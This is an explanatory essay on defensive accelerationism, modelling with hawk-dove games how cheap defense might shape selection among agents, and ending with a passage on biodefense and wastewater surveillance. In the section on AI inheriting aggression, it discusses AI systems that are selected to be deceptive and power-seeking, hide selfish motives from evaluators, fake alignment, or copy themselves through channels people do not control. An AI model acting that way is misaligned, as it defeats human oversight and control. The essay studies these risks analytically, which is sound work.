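# Defensive accelerationism as a program to shape selection among future agents

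## What defensive accelerationism proposes

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a proposal to speed up the development of technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the label in November 2023 as a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technical progress of all kinds. Buterin intends the "d" to stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

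Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in reply to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had published the month before. Andreessen wanted markets to build more technology and dismissed fear of progress as an ideology of stagnation. Buterin agrees with much of this. He shows a chart of life expectancy on which even the two world wars look like dips in a long climb, and he thinks delaying technology by a decade would do enormous harm. But he argues that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead people to develop the technologies the world most needs. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

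Buterin was also answering people who wanted to slow down. Many of those who worry about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) favored a halt, or a single international consortium in charge of the most advanced systems. Buterin takes the danger seriously, including the risk of human extinction, but he distrusts the consortium and any other plan that gives a small group enormous power and hopes they will use it well. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would prefer one body to have advanced AI alone for ten years or everyone to wait ten years for it, and a majority chose waiting every time. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) was not much impressed, pointing out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. The polls also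 offered only monopoly or delay, which makes them poor evidence of any demand for d/acc.

### An older idea under a new name

Buterin describes d/acc to readers from the effective altruism movement as "a re-branding" of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an ancient precedent in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who hoped to make aggressive war impractical by teaching besieged cities how to defend themselves.

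The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which argues that bans are weak. When a technology promises large profits and many governments act independently, somebody will probably build it, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach could end humanity. But people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before offensive ones reached many independent powers. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to come quickly and biological weapons as late as possible.

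Buterin would be uncomfortable with some of the other views in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom saw a strong case for more surveillance, though preferably the kind that also lets citizens watch the people monitoring them. He thought that in an extreme case a coalition might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a world-ending technology. He also counted advances that help offense and defense equally as a gain for security if "responsible" countries made them. Buterin criticizes e/acc enthusiasm for military technology because it relies on this same sort of bet, that the strongest power will reliably be one of the good guys.

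Sandberg explains why acceleration might succeed where restraint fails. He reviewed historical attempts to stop technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and found that none of the bans was completely effective. Bans can work where a technology needs large and visible facilities, where few people want it, or where one authority decides. They tend to fail where small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have strong reasons to do so. A single party acting alone can break a ban, but it can also help acceleration, since one willing funder can start a vaccine project even if every other funder has mistakenly turned it down.

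Sandberg's account builds partly on *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), in which he and four co-authors developed the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. The paper covers safety technologies and substitutes as well as defensive technologies. A seat belt is defensive because it protects people without changing how the car runs. A lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon is a safety technology because it modifies the weapon. Solar power is a substitute for coal. The approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to shift its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one lens for governing innovation, to be used alongside others.

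### Four areas of defense

Much of d/acc depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to take or destroy something with those its holder needs to keep it. A situation is defense-dominant when defending takes far fewer resources than attacking. Buterin wants to move the world toward defense dominance in four areas, two physical and two digital.

Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks its most underrated part is resilient infrastructure. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation, so tools that let people live without long supply chains could save more lives than interceptors. Biological defense applies the same idea to disease. Buterin imagines a system that could go from the first cases of a new disease to vaccines that local laboratories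 can make and check, all within a month. One of his examples of cyber defense is the web browser, which runs each application in a walled-off compartment where it cannot freely read files on the user's computer.

People agree less easily on who the attacker is in informational defense than in cyber defense. A hacker who empties a digital wallet is clearly attacking its owner, but people disagree bitterly about who is spreading misinformation. Buterin's favorite tool for informational defense is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm picks notes that users across the political spectrum approve, so a large faction cannot win on numbers alone. He also likes prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price gives a running estimate of the event's probability.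 When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Buterin found such a market useful for judging which pieces of hourly news mattered. He admits that these markets are often flawed, with little trading on any but the biggest events, and suggests that AI traders could add trading on the smaller ones.

He also admits that he is partly "shoehorning" these tools into the language of defense, since some of them help well-meaning people find agreement and do not ward anybody off. His example is Pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement between groups who otherwise disagree. The offense-defense balance is also a much looser idea for information than for walls or passwords, because it is hard to say how many resources an attack takes until people agree on what counts as an attack.

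Nielsen doubts that technologies are easy to sort into offensive and defensive in any area. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group can let people die by withholding a vaccine, yet nobody would call the vaccine an offensive technology. Buterin had anticipated this objection and compared defense to freedom, a principle that people find useful even though they disagree about exactly what it covers. That seems right for a funder deciding about air filters, but it is less reassuring for general-purpose technologies, whose mix of effects Sandberg considers too hard to predict for the method to work well.

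### Removing one element at a time

Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (January 2025), gave the full formula as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He defended it by asking what remains if one part is dropped.

Without defense, the program would amount to many independent groups building whatever they like. Buterin grants that this may prevent any one faction from establishing a worldwide dictatorship. But where attackers have the advantage, a catastrophe is always possible, and so is a protector who offers safety and then stays in power permanently. This approach also doesn't help if AI systems disempower humans as a whole.

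Without decentralization, safety comes from central control, as in a hypothetical scenario Buterin cites in which everybody wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He gives Covid as an example, since government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

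Buterin objects to giving up acceleration and slowing down instead, because delay does harm and because, outside a totalitarian world, whoever cheats the most gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but he does not think it can work forever.

The case against slowing down is the weakest of these, and Buterin has partly retreated from it. Critics in AI safety told him that superintelligence might be a few years away, much too soon for defensive technology to be ready. He called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and added two stopgaps: legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause industrial AI hardware. His more recent views on slowing down are unclear. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported on November 3, 2026 that Buterin thinks a brake on AI is hopeless. Six days later Francis (2026),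 in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that he supported slowing the race to build AI data centers. Both reports may be accurate, since he could want a slowdown without expecting one.

Buterin still opposes central control. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (December 1, 2026), he opposes a strategy he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories take the lead, press for a worldwide halt and share the gains afterwards. He argues that if several laboratories adopted it, they would end up racing one another. He would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that no single organization holds a decisive advantage.

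Matt Clifford took up the idea with a different emphasis in May 2024, when he announced a program called "def/acc" at Entrepreneurs First, a firm that invests in people before they have a company. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) wrote that society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses, and that strengthening the shield has almost no trade-offs. He asks what tools governments will need against terrorists, and gives better missile defense as an example. His definition leaves out decentralization, which is part of Buterin's own test. Clifford's version does not conflict with d/acc, but it is compatible with a good deal of central power.

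Decentralization is hard to define as a requirement, because much technology that looks decentralized to its users depends on a few big producers. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) observes that a household can run a solar panel, but only a large group can manufacture one.

### Mountains, steppes and castles

Buterin ties defense to decentralization because, he argues, decentralized, democratic and liberal orders thrive when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule of the strongest.

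Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons a lot of power, settles major questions by referendum and is protected by mountains. Another is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the scholar James C. Scott described societies that stayed free of states largely because of the terrain. Buterin sees the opposite of good government on the Eurasian steppes, which are flat and open to any army. He thinks the sea can protect a society as mountains do, and that the best combination is easy trade and difficult invasion.

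When defense is easy, a society also needs less policing, whatever its geography, and this removes some of the usual excuses for central power. Buterin argues that a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker, and that faster vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

The mechanism is more persuasive than the history. Two mountain societies and a grassland are a small sample, and Buterin chose them himself. He also credits Switzerland's survival partly to excellent political strategy. Medieval castles, another of his cases, are a counterexample. They were superb defensive technology, but they protected the feudal lords who could afford them, including from the peasants outside. Buterin says in the 2025 essay that he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not like that of the lords. Easy defense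 is therefore not enough to produce a free society, because who holds the defenses matters as much as how strong they are.

### From protecting people to shaping selection

Buterin argues mainly from human safety and freedom. The larger claim, that defense that takes few resources could change which kinds of agents prosper over the long run, is partly reconstructed from other authors' work. An agent is anything that uses resources to pursue goals, such as a person, a company, a state or an AI system. Selection occurs when agents with some traits gain resources or copies faster than others, so that those traits spread. An aggressive agent gains by taking or destroying what others hold, while an expansionist agent gains by growing or claiming unowned resources quickly, whether or not it attacks anyone.

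Bostrom's 2002 paper contains both the worry about selection and the idea of differential development, but in separate places. In an appendix he imagines machine intelligences that copy themselves almost instantly, so that they evolve far faster than humans do. Some spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything they value that doesn't help them compete. He fears that more efficient competitors would drive these hobbyists extinct unless property rights were nearly perfect. Even with such rights, the hobbyists would survive but hold a shrinking share of all resources. Suppose a hobbyist's wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while a rival who starts with the same amount grows theirs by 3 percent. After 500 years the hobbyist is many times richer than at the start but owns less than 1 percent of their combined wealth.

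Strong defense could keep the hobbyists from being robbed, roughly as those property rights would, but it would not make them grow faster. Bostrom's proposed remedy was a single decision-maker at the highest level, perhaps a democratic world government, that could tilt competition in the hobbyists' favor.

Buterin also writes that in any universe with competition, civilizations where humans take a back seat to machines would outperform those where humans insist on control. A civilization could lose this competition without being attacked, and his answer is to join human minds more closely to computers rather than build better defenses. He comes nearest to the selection argument in the 2025 essay, where he asks for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The tools he wants are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying.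 If the world had enough of them, any agent would gain less from aggression, whatever its values.

For d/acc to shape selection, then, several things have to be true together:

1. Spending can put defense ahead. People have to recognize protective technologies early, and extra effort has to bring them forward in time. D/acc needs this even if its only aim is to keep people alive.
2. The lead lasts. If attackers catch up within a decade, an aggressive agent only has to wait. Nielsen's main worry belongs here. He asks what happens if there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that anyone could make and that could end civilization, and he finds no answer to them in d/acc.
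3. The lead favors non-aggressive agents. Cheap defense has to make aggression unprofitable, and it has to protect peaceful agents and not just shelter the strong, as castles did.
4. Fast expansion does not cancel the gain. An agent that never attacks anyone can still end up with nearly everything if it claims unowned resources sooner or grows faster than the rest. Defense protects what agents already hold, and most of what they might one day compete for has no owner yet.

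## How cheap defense could favor non-aggressive agents

The selection argument is easiest to build from *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* by Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who was not writing about d/acc. Assadi asks whether competition might lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. Such a future need not be bad, and not all competition leads to one. Companies competing for customers under rules that a government deliberately set do not count, because somebody chose to have that competition.

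Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. The same land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. The losers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have turned the change down. But Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world, so nobody faced that choice. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he admits that there are no memoirs from the period to check this against, and he offers it only as a plausible outline.

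A few groups of hunter-gatherers survived because farmers could not reach them. The Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, may be one example. Until ships could get there, the ocean in effect gave them a strong defensive advantage, so they did not have to outgrow the farmers or sign a treaty with them. Some of them still live much as their ancestors did.

### Three ways to stop unchosen competition

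Assadi thinks that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, and that nothing else could. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that help in competition but that people dislike. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers make and enforce such rules among themselves. In a small example he borrows from the economist Elinor Ostrom, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licenses in the 1970s, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They needed no police, because any fisher who found an intruder in his spot had good reason to object. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let each group ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future.

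A world government and a treaty both address a collective action problem, in which each actor gains from doing something that does the group more harm than good, by getting all or nearly all actors to stop. Defense can work for a single group even if the others don't stop. Assadi supposes that people will one day run minds on computers, copy them and edit them to work harder. A country that banned the harshest editing would then fall behind economically. If rich countries could easily invade poor ones, the ban would last only if the rest of the world adopted it too. If invasion were nearly impossible, the country could keep its ban and accept being poorer.

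That removes the need for agreement between groups, but not within them. A well-defended country still contains rival companies, parties and perhaps digital minds, and somebody has to make rules for them. Assadi accepts in the interview that this is a separate problem.

Assadi's idea of defense is also broader than Buterin's. He imagines each country using an antimatter bomb that could blow up the entire world to deter interference from rivals. He credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that it is strange to call such a bomb defensive. It would still serve Assadi's purpose, because he cares about whether groups can protect their resources without heavy limits on how they use them. D/acc would rule the bomb out. Buterin's program therefore covers only some of the ways the world could reach the condition Assadi describes, though they are the ones that do not put everybody at risk.

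### How much defense could change the odds

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound, meaning a figure that the true probability cannot fall below:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

The upright bar means "given", so each probability after the first applies only if the earlier conditions have failed. The result is only a lower bound because none of the conditions guarantees success. A world government, for example, could exist and still govern badly. On Hear This Idea, Assadi put his own estimate of the lower bound at about one in ten, without much confidence.

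Suppose, using invented figures, that someone sees a 0.7 chance that no world government will form, a 0.6 chance that strong coordination will then fail as well, and a 0.5 chance that there will be no strong defensive advantage either. The bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If work on defense lowers the last figure to 0.4, the bound falls to 0.168, a drop of about four percentage points, or one fifth.

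The size of the drop depends heavily on the other two figures, since defense affects the bound only where government and coordination have both failed. If an optimist about treaties put the chance that coordination fails at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the same improvement in defense would lower the bound by only 1.4 points.

The figures also affect one another. Assadi observes that the more technology favors defense, the bigger the economic lead a country would need to overwhelm all the others. A world government could come about through conquest, so better defense makes one less likely. Suppose the work that lowers the last figure from 0.5 to 0.4 also raises the first from 0.7 to 0.8. The bound is then 0.192, and more than half of the gain is lost. If the first figure rises to 0.875, all of it is lost. Buterin would probably welcome a lower chance of world conquest, but anyone who judges d/acc by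 its effect on evolutionary futures has to count the lower chance of a world government against it.

Assadi's formula applies only if humanity does not first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI, so he multiplies the result by the chance of avoiding those outcomes. With a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe, 0.21 becomes 0.189. If defense work lowers the last factor to 0.4 and also halves the chance of catastrophe, the result is about 0.16, compared with about 0.15 if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. Saving people therefore makes an evolutionary future slightly more likely, because only a surviving civilization can have one. This is no argument against saving them, but it means that d/acc's value for safety can differ from its value for selection.

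The drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is the least certain number here. Assadi's paper leaves open whether technology will eventually favor defense, and he says in the interview that people probably cannot do much about defensive advantage, because it depends on what gets invented. D/acc is more or less a bet that they can. Sandberg's argument that one willing funder can make a protective technology arrive sooner gives that bet some support, but shifting the overall balance between attack and defense is a much larger task than speeding up a vaccine.

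### Hawks, doves and defended doves

In the formula, the world either has a defensive advantage or lacks one. A simple game shows that a partial advantage could do more good than one might expect.

Biologists use the hawk-dove game to study how often animals fight. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, each time over a prize. Hawks always attack, while doves never do, and two doves who meet split the prize. A member's payoff is its average gain or loss per meeting, and members with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. The population reaches an equilibrium, a mix with no tendency to change, when hawks and doves have the same payoff.

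Let the prize, V, be worth 10. When two hawks meet, one takes the prize and the other loses 20 through injury. Each has an even chance of winning, so a hawk that meets a hawk averages (10 − 20) / 2 = −5. When two doves meet, they get 5 each.

The usual game gives doves no protection, so modeling defense requires an extra term. Let d be the probability that a dove under attack keeps the prize, which is worth 10. If the dove keeps the prize, the attacker loses 10. Otherwise, the attacker takes it. A hawk that meets a dove therefore averages 10(1 − d) − 10d = 10 − 20d, and the dove averages 10d.

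Now let h be the share of hawks in the population:

- Hawks average −5h + (10 − 20d)(1 − h).
- Doves average 10dh + 5(1 − h).

Setting these equal gives h = (1 − 4d) / (2 − 2d) for d up to 0.25. Above that, hawks always earn less than doves and die out.

| Chance that a dove keeps the prize (d) | Hawk's average gain from attacking a dove | Equilibrium share of hawks | Average payoff for everyone |
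|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1/3 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1/8 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 or more | 5 or less | 0 | 5 |

With no defense, hawks make up half the population. They do not take over completely because they injure one another more often as their numbers grow. Even when doves keep their prize in only one attack out of five, hawks shrink to an eighth of the population. The average payoff nearly doubles because fewer meetings end in injury.

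Hawks disappear at d = 0.25 even though attacking a dove still yields 5 on average, and attacking stays profitable until d reaches 0.5. For hawks to disappear, aggression only has to yield less than living peacefully, and two doves who share the prize get 5 each. The value of peaceful dealings therefore matters about as much as the strength of defense. If doves wasted so much in dealing with each other that each got only 3, d would have to reach 0.35 before hawks died out. This fits Buterin's view that the best situation combines easy trade with difficult invasion.

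### What the result depends on

The attacker has to lose something when an attack fails. A hacker in another country may be able to try a thousand passwords and lose nothing when they all fail. Leaders who send conscripts to fight also escape much of the harm. If hawks lose nothing by failing, doves have to keep the prize half the time before hawks die out, and at d = 0.2 hawks still make up 30 percent of the population. If each failure takes 40 from a hawk's payoff, a one-in-ten chance of keeping the prize is enough to eliminate hawks. Technology that identifies attackers, or makes them bear losses in some other way, could therefore help doves as much as technology that stops attacks.

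Protection also has to go to the right agents. Suppose armor reduces what a hawk loses when another hawk beats it from 20 to 10. Hawks then take over the entire population if doves have no defense. They make up three quarters of it at d = 0.1 and a third at d = 0.2. The threshold stays at 0.25 because a lone hawk among doves has no other hawks to fight. Below the threshold, though, protecting hawks from one another leaves more of them in the population, which is a small-scale version of the problem with medieval castles.

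Defense must also take little from the doves. If it lowers each dove's payoff by 1 per meeting, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.3. Once hawks are gone, a dove that drops its defense gets 5 while defended doves get 4, so undefended doves multiply until hawks can survive again. People who skip vaccines after a disease has become rare create the same problem. Assadi's point that defense needs no collective action holds best where protection takes little upkeep or, like the ocean around the Andaman Islands, none.

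A population also takes time to reach equilibrium. Assadi thinks technology has lately changed too fast for any one set of practices to become dominant worldwide, because what works at one level of technology may not work at the next. Selection could become stronger again if progress slows. The table shows where a population would settle if d stayed constant for long enough, but d may well change before then.

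Finally, conquest is the only way to get ahead in this game, but outside it an agent could also do so by growing faster on land nobody owns. Assadi concedes in the interview that even if violence were impossible, selection could still favor the agents most eager to grab things.

### Whether AI systems inherit aggression

Hawks in the game have hawk offspring. Animals pass on traits through their genes, but it is less clear what a company, a country or an AI system passes on. The question has come up most directly for AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. There are many AI systems, some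 do better than others, and developers reuse what worked. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking and to have few moral constraints.

If he is right, AI aggression is heritable, as the hawk-dove argument requires, but competition is already selecting for aggressive agents. Defense would have to reverse that trend, not just give non-aggressive agents a slight advantage in an otherwise even contest.

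Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. They object that dog breeding meets them too, yet has produced the opposite of selfishness. For generations people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed dogs that attacked humans or prevented those dogs from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which domesticated animals have offspring, while feral animals have escaped that control. House cats are in between, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were firmly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. Their example is GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

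*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It compares training a single AI model to the development of one organism. In this analogy, developers, consumers and regulators act like evolutionary forces on a population when they decide which models to use, copy or ban.

The domestication reply is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but it is much less reassuring about what selection will produce, because that depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred dogs for fighting, and that an army that kept copying its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them too.

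They also use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and helped to bankrupt the company. But airline passengers care about safety because they are the ones who die in crashes. Someone who buys an AI agent to break into other people's computers isn't the victim, so ordinary consumer pressure will not weed such agents out. Cheap defense could help, because if break-ins rarely succeed and often leave the buyer worse off, demand for the agents should fall and developers should make fewer of them. The hawk-dove reasoning then applies to the owners' profits and doesn't require AI systems to have their own drive to survive or multiply.

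Boudry and Friederich have another reason to doubt that selection will shape AI much. Developers constantly borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and they redesign systems in big leaps instead of small steps. The hawk-dove result still holds fairly well with borrowing. If agents that are doing badly copy the strategy of agents that are doing well, the population moves toward the same share of hawks, probably faster than if the losers had to die out. The agents may only need to copy something as small as a prompt, the written instructions a model works from. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 that produced evolved prompts. But agents can also easily drop a strategy they have copied, so an agent that turned peaceful last year because peaceful agents were doing better may turn aggressive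 again next year.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems greedy and dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. The two philosophers do not think that escape would necessarily have this result, since intelligent machines might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind competition. But a system that spreads like a computer virus needs computers it can break into. Secure computers would therefore help by letting humans keep deciding which AI systems to copy, a benefit that the hawk-dove game leaves out.

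### Fewer attacks or fewer attackers

Defense can deter aggressive agents from attacking or reduce their number. In the hawk-dove game, hawks always attack, so the only way to have fewer attacks is to have fewer hawks. Real agents are more flexible, so defense could reduce attacks without reducing the number of aggressive agents.

The game can include a third type, an opportunist, which attacks when that earns more than sharing and otherwise behaves like a dove. Suppose that d is 0.3 and that the population is 80 percent doves and 20 percent opportunists. Nobody attacks, so an observer could not tell this population from one made up entirely of doves. Everyone earns 5, so selection favors neither type and the opportunists stay at 20 percent. Then somebody invents a better weapon, which lowers d to 0.1 and raises the average gain from raiding a dove to 8. The opportunists start raiding. At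 first they average 5.4 while the doves average 4.2, so they spread until they make up a third of the population.

So cheap defense changes how agents behave more reliably than it changes which agents exist. That is enough for Buterin's main purpose, since people are as safe from an attacker who has given up as from one who never existed. The claim about selection also requires aggressive agents to become a smaller share of the population even while they aren't attacking, which will happen only if being ready to attack puts them at a disadvantage.

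Staying ready to attack often puts an agent at a disadvantage. Armies and weapons are expensive to maintain, and trading partners may avoid anyone who keeps too many of them. Assadi suggests that digital minds under competition might lose traits that no longer serve a purpose, much as whales lost their feet. A taste for raiding could disappear in the same way if raids never worked, though perhaps slowly. If staying ready to attack lowers the opportunists' growth by 1 percent per generation compared with the doves', they fall from 20 percent of the population to about 8 percent after 100 generations. Digital minds, unlike countries, could go through 100 generations quickly. But if the readiness is only a few lines in a prompt, keeping it may barely slow an opportunist's growth.

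Breeders have a more direct method, because they can remove an aggressive animal before it has offspring. Aggressive AI systems are difficult to recognize. Boudry and Friederich grant that a selfish system that understood its situation might hide its motives to avoid being weeded out. They reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that for selection to produce selfishness, the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. Their reply is a fair account of where selfishness comes from, but it does not help much with systems that have become selfish in some other way.

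*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this problem. In the model, people penalize some types of AI by reducing the number of copies those types can make, and in the simplest case selection favors whichever type then grows fastest. That type could be genuinely aligned, meaning that it wants what people want. But a system could also escape the penalty by appearing aligned to its evaluators, or by copying itself through channels that people do not control. A further question in the paper is whether alignment that people establish this way would last once AI systems no longer need human permission to multiply.

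Defense has one advantage over weeding out aggressive agents because it doesn't require knowing which agents are aggressive. A strong lock stops a thief whether or not he looks honest, and this is much of defense's appeal to Buterin. But a lock treats a thief who is waiting for his chance the same way it treats an honest visitor, so defense cannot by itself make non-aggressive agents more common.

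This makes the timing of defense important. Assadi warns that competition can change what agents value, and that if people later stop it, the agents it has already shaped will choose the future from then on. Strong defenses need to arrive early to protect a population that still includes many peaceful agents, because after a long period of successful raiding they would protect the raiders instead.

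## Biodefense and resilient infrastructure

Diseases spread in the same ways whether they came from an animal or a laboratory, so a city can defend itself against a biological attack without knowing that one occurred. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines how this might work in 2042, when a new virus appears in the reader's city. Wastewater monitoring and social media analysis detected the previous two threats early enough to stop them completely, but this time prediction markets give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Within a day after scientists sequence the virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes of air in a room. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make should follow within weeks. At first, most people just rely on the filters and ventilation in their buildings.

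Two months later the virus has disappeared. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home if they tested positive, and that was enough. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

### The arithmetic of spread

The story depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose a virus starts at 3. If clean air halves transmission, the number falls to 1.5. If masks and staying home then cut the remaining transmission by 40 percent, it falls to 0.9:

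3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

If 60 percent of people followed Buterin's protocol and each of them prevented two thirds of the infections they would otherwise have caused, transmission would fall by 40 percent.

With 1,000 initial cases and a reproduction number of 3, the tenth round of infection would bring about 59 million new cases, assuming the virus did not run out of people to infect. At 1.5 it would bring about 58,000, and at 0.9 about 350. But an outbreak at 0.9 dies out slowly. If each round takes five days, it would still produce about 280 new cases per round after two months. For the virus to be nearly gone by then, as in Buterin's story, the reproduction number would have to be about 0.56.

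Clean air also cannot block every route of infection. Suppose each patient infects three people, one of them by touch or at very close range, where a filter does little. Clean air would then have to prevent 75 percent of the other two infections to bring the total down to 1.5.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests much larger cuts in transmission. He was answering a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin supposes that better air could reduce transmission fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected could reduce it threefold, and strengthening the immune defenses of the airways could reduce it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Estimates of the reproduction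 number of measles in a population without immunity commonly run from 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would be barely enough and a tenfold cut would be too small. Buterin's figures are rough guesses, and trials of clean air have found much smaller effects so far.

### Finding an outbreak early

Wastewater is useful for early detection because everybody contributes to it, including people who feel well or never see a doctor. Most programs test it with PCR, a sensitive method that copies a genetic sequence until there is enough to measure, but somebody has to choose the sequence first. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, but it reads less of any single pathogen, according to *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*. The abundance of bacteria in sewage makes this worse. *Sequencing the wastewater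 virome* reports that even after researchers removed solids and bacterial cells, they could assign fewer than 0.6 percent of the fragments they read to viruses. Most of the viruses they can detect in sewage infect bacteria or plants.

CASPER, a US network of laboratories, monitors wastewater by reading about a billion pairs of genetic fragments per sample. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected between December 2023 and December 2025 from 27 sites in nine states, which serve 13 million people. The results followed the clinical trends for Covid-19, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus.

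SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organization in the CASPER network, reports that the network's first detection of wild measles came from a single case among more than a million people. By March 2026 the network had found measles 21 times, but SecureBio acknowledges that it would also need to know how many cases the network missed. Lungfish (2026), a group that sequences wastewater, found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case there to health authorities.

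CASPER's fastest result took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying health officials. SecureBio thinks five days is within reach, and eventually three with much more investment. With a reproduction number of 3 and five days between rounds of infection, cases grow almost fivefold in seven days but less than twofold in three. If clean air has reduced the reproduction number to 1.5, cases less than double even in seven days, so early warning matters most where other defenses are weak.

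SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes using sequencing data to spot known pathogens and detect genetically engineered constructs. One sign of engineering is a fragment that joins part of a familiar viral genome to a sequence that does not belong there. Looking for such fragments can expose a modified virus even if no one predicted which virus an attacker would choose, but it can miss a virus with no recognizable part, even when everything in the sample has been sequenced.

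Air monitoring is further behind. Buterin lists real-time testing of people and their surroundings as still under development. SecureBio instead sends field workers around Boston to collect nasal swabs, which it pools and sequences. It had collected more than 16,000 by March 2026.

In the United States, public money for detection shrank while the methods improved. Center for Health Security (2026) puts federal funding for genomic surveillance at about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025, when programs had about 1,500 sites covering roughly 45 percent of the population. Funding fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the budget request for 2027 was $70 million. For wastewater alone, Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026) reports a proposed cut from $125 million to $25 million a year. Ladyzhets (2026) warned in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* that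 a gap between contracts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would further restrict the data, though the agency was still updating its *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) on October 9.

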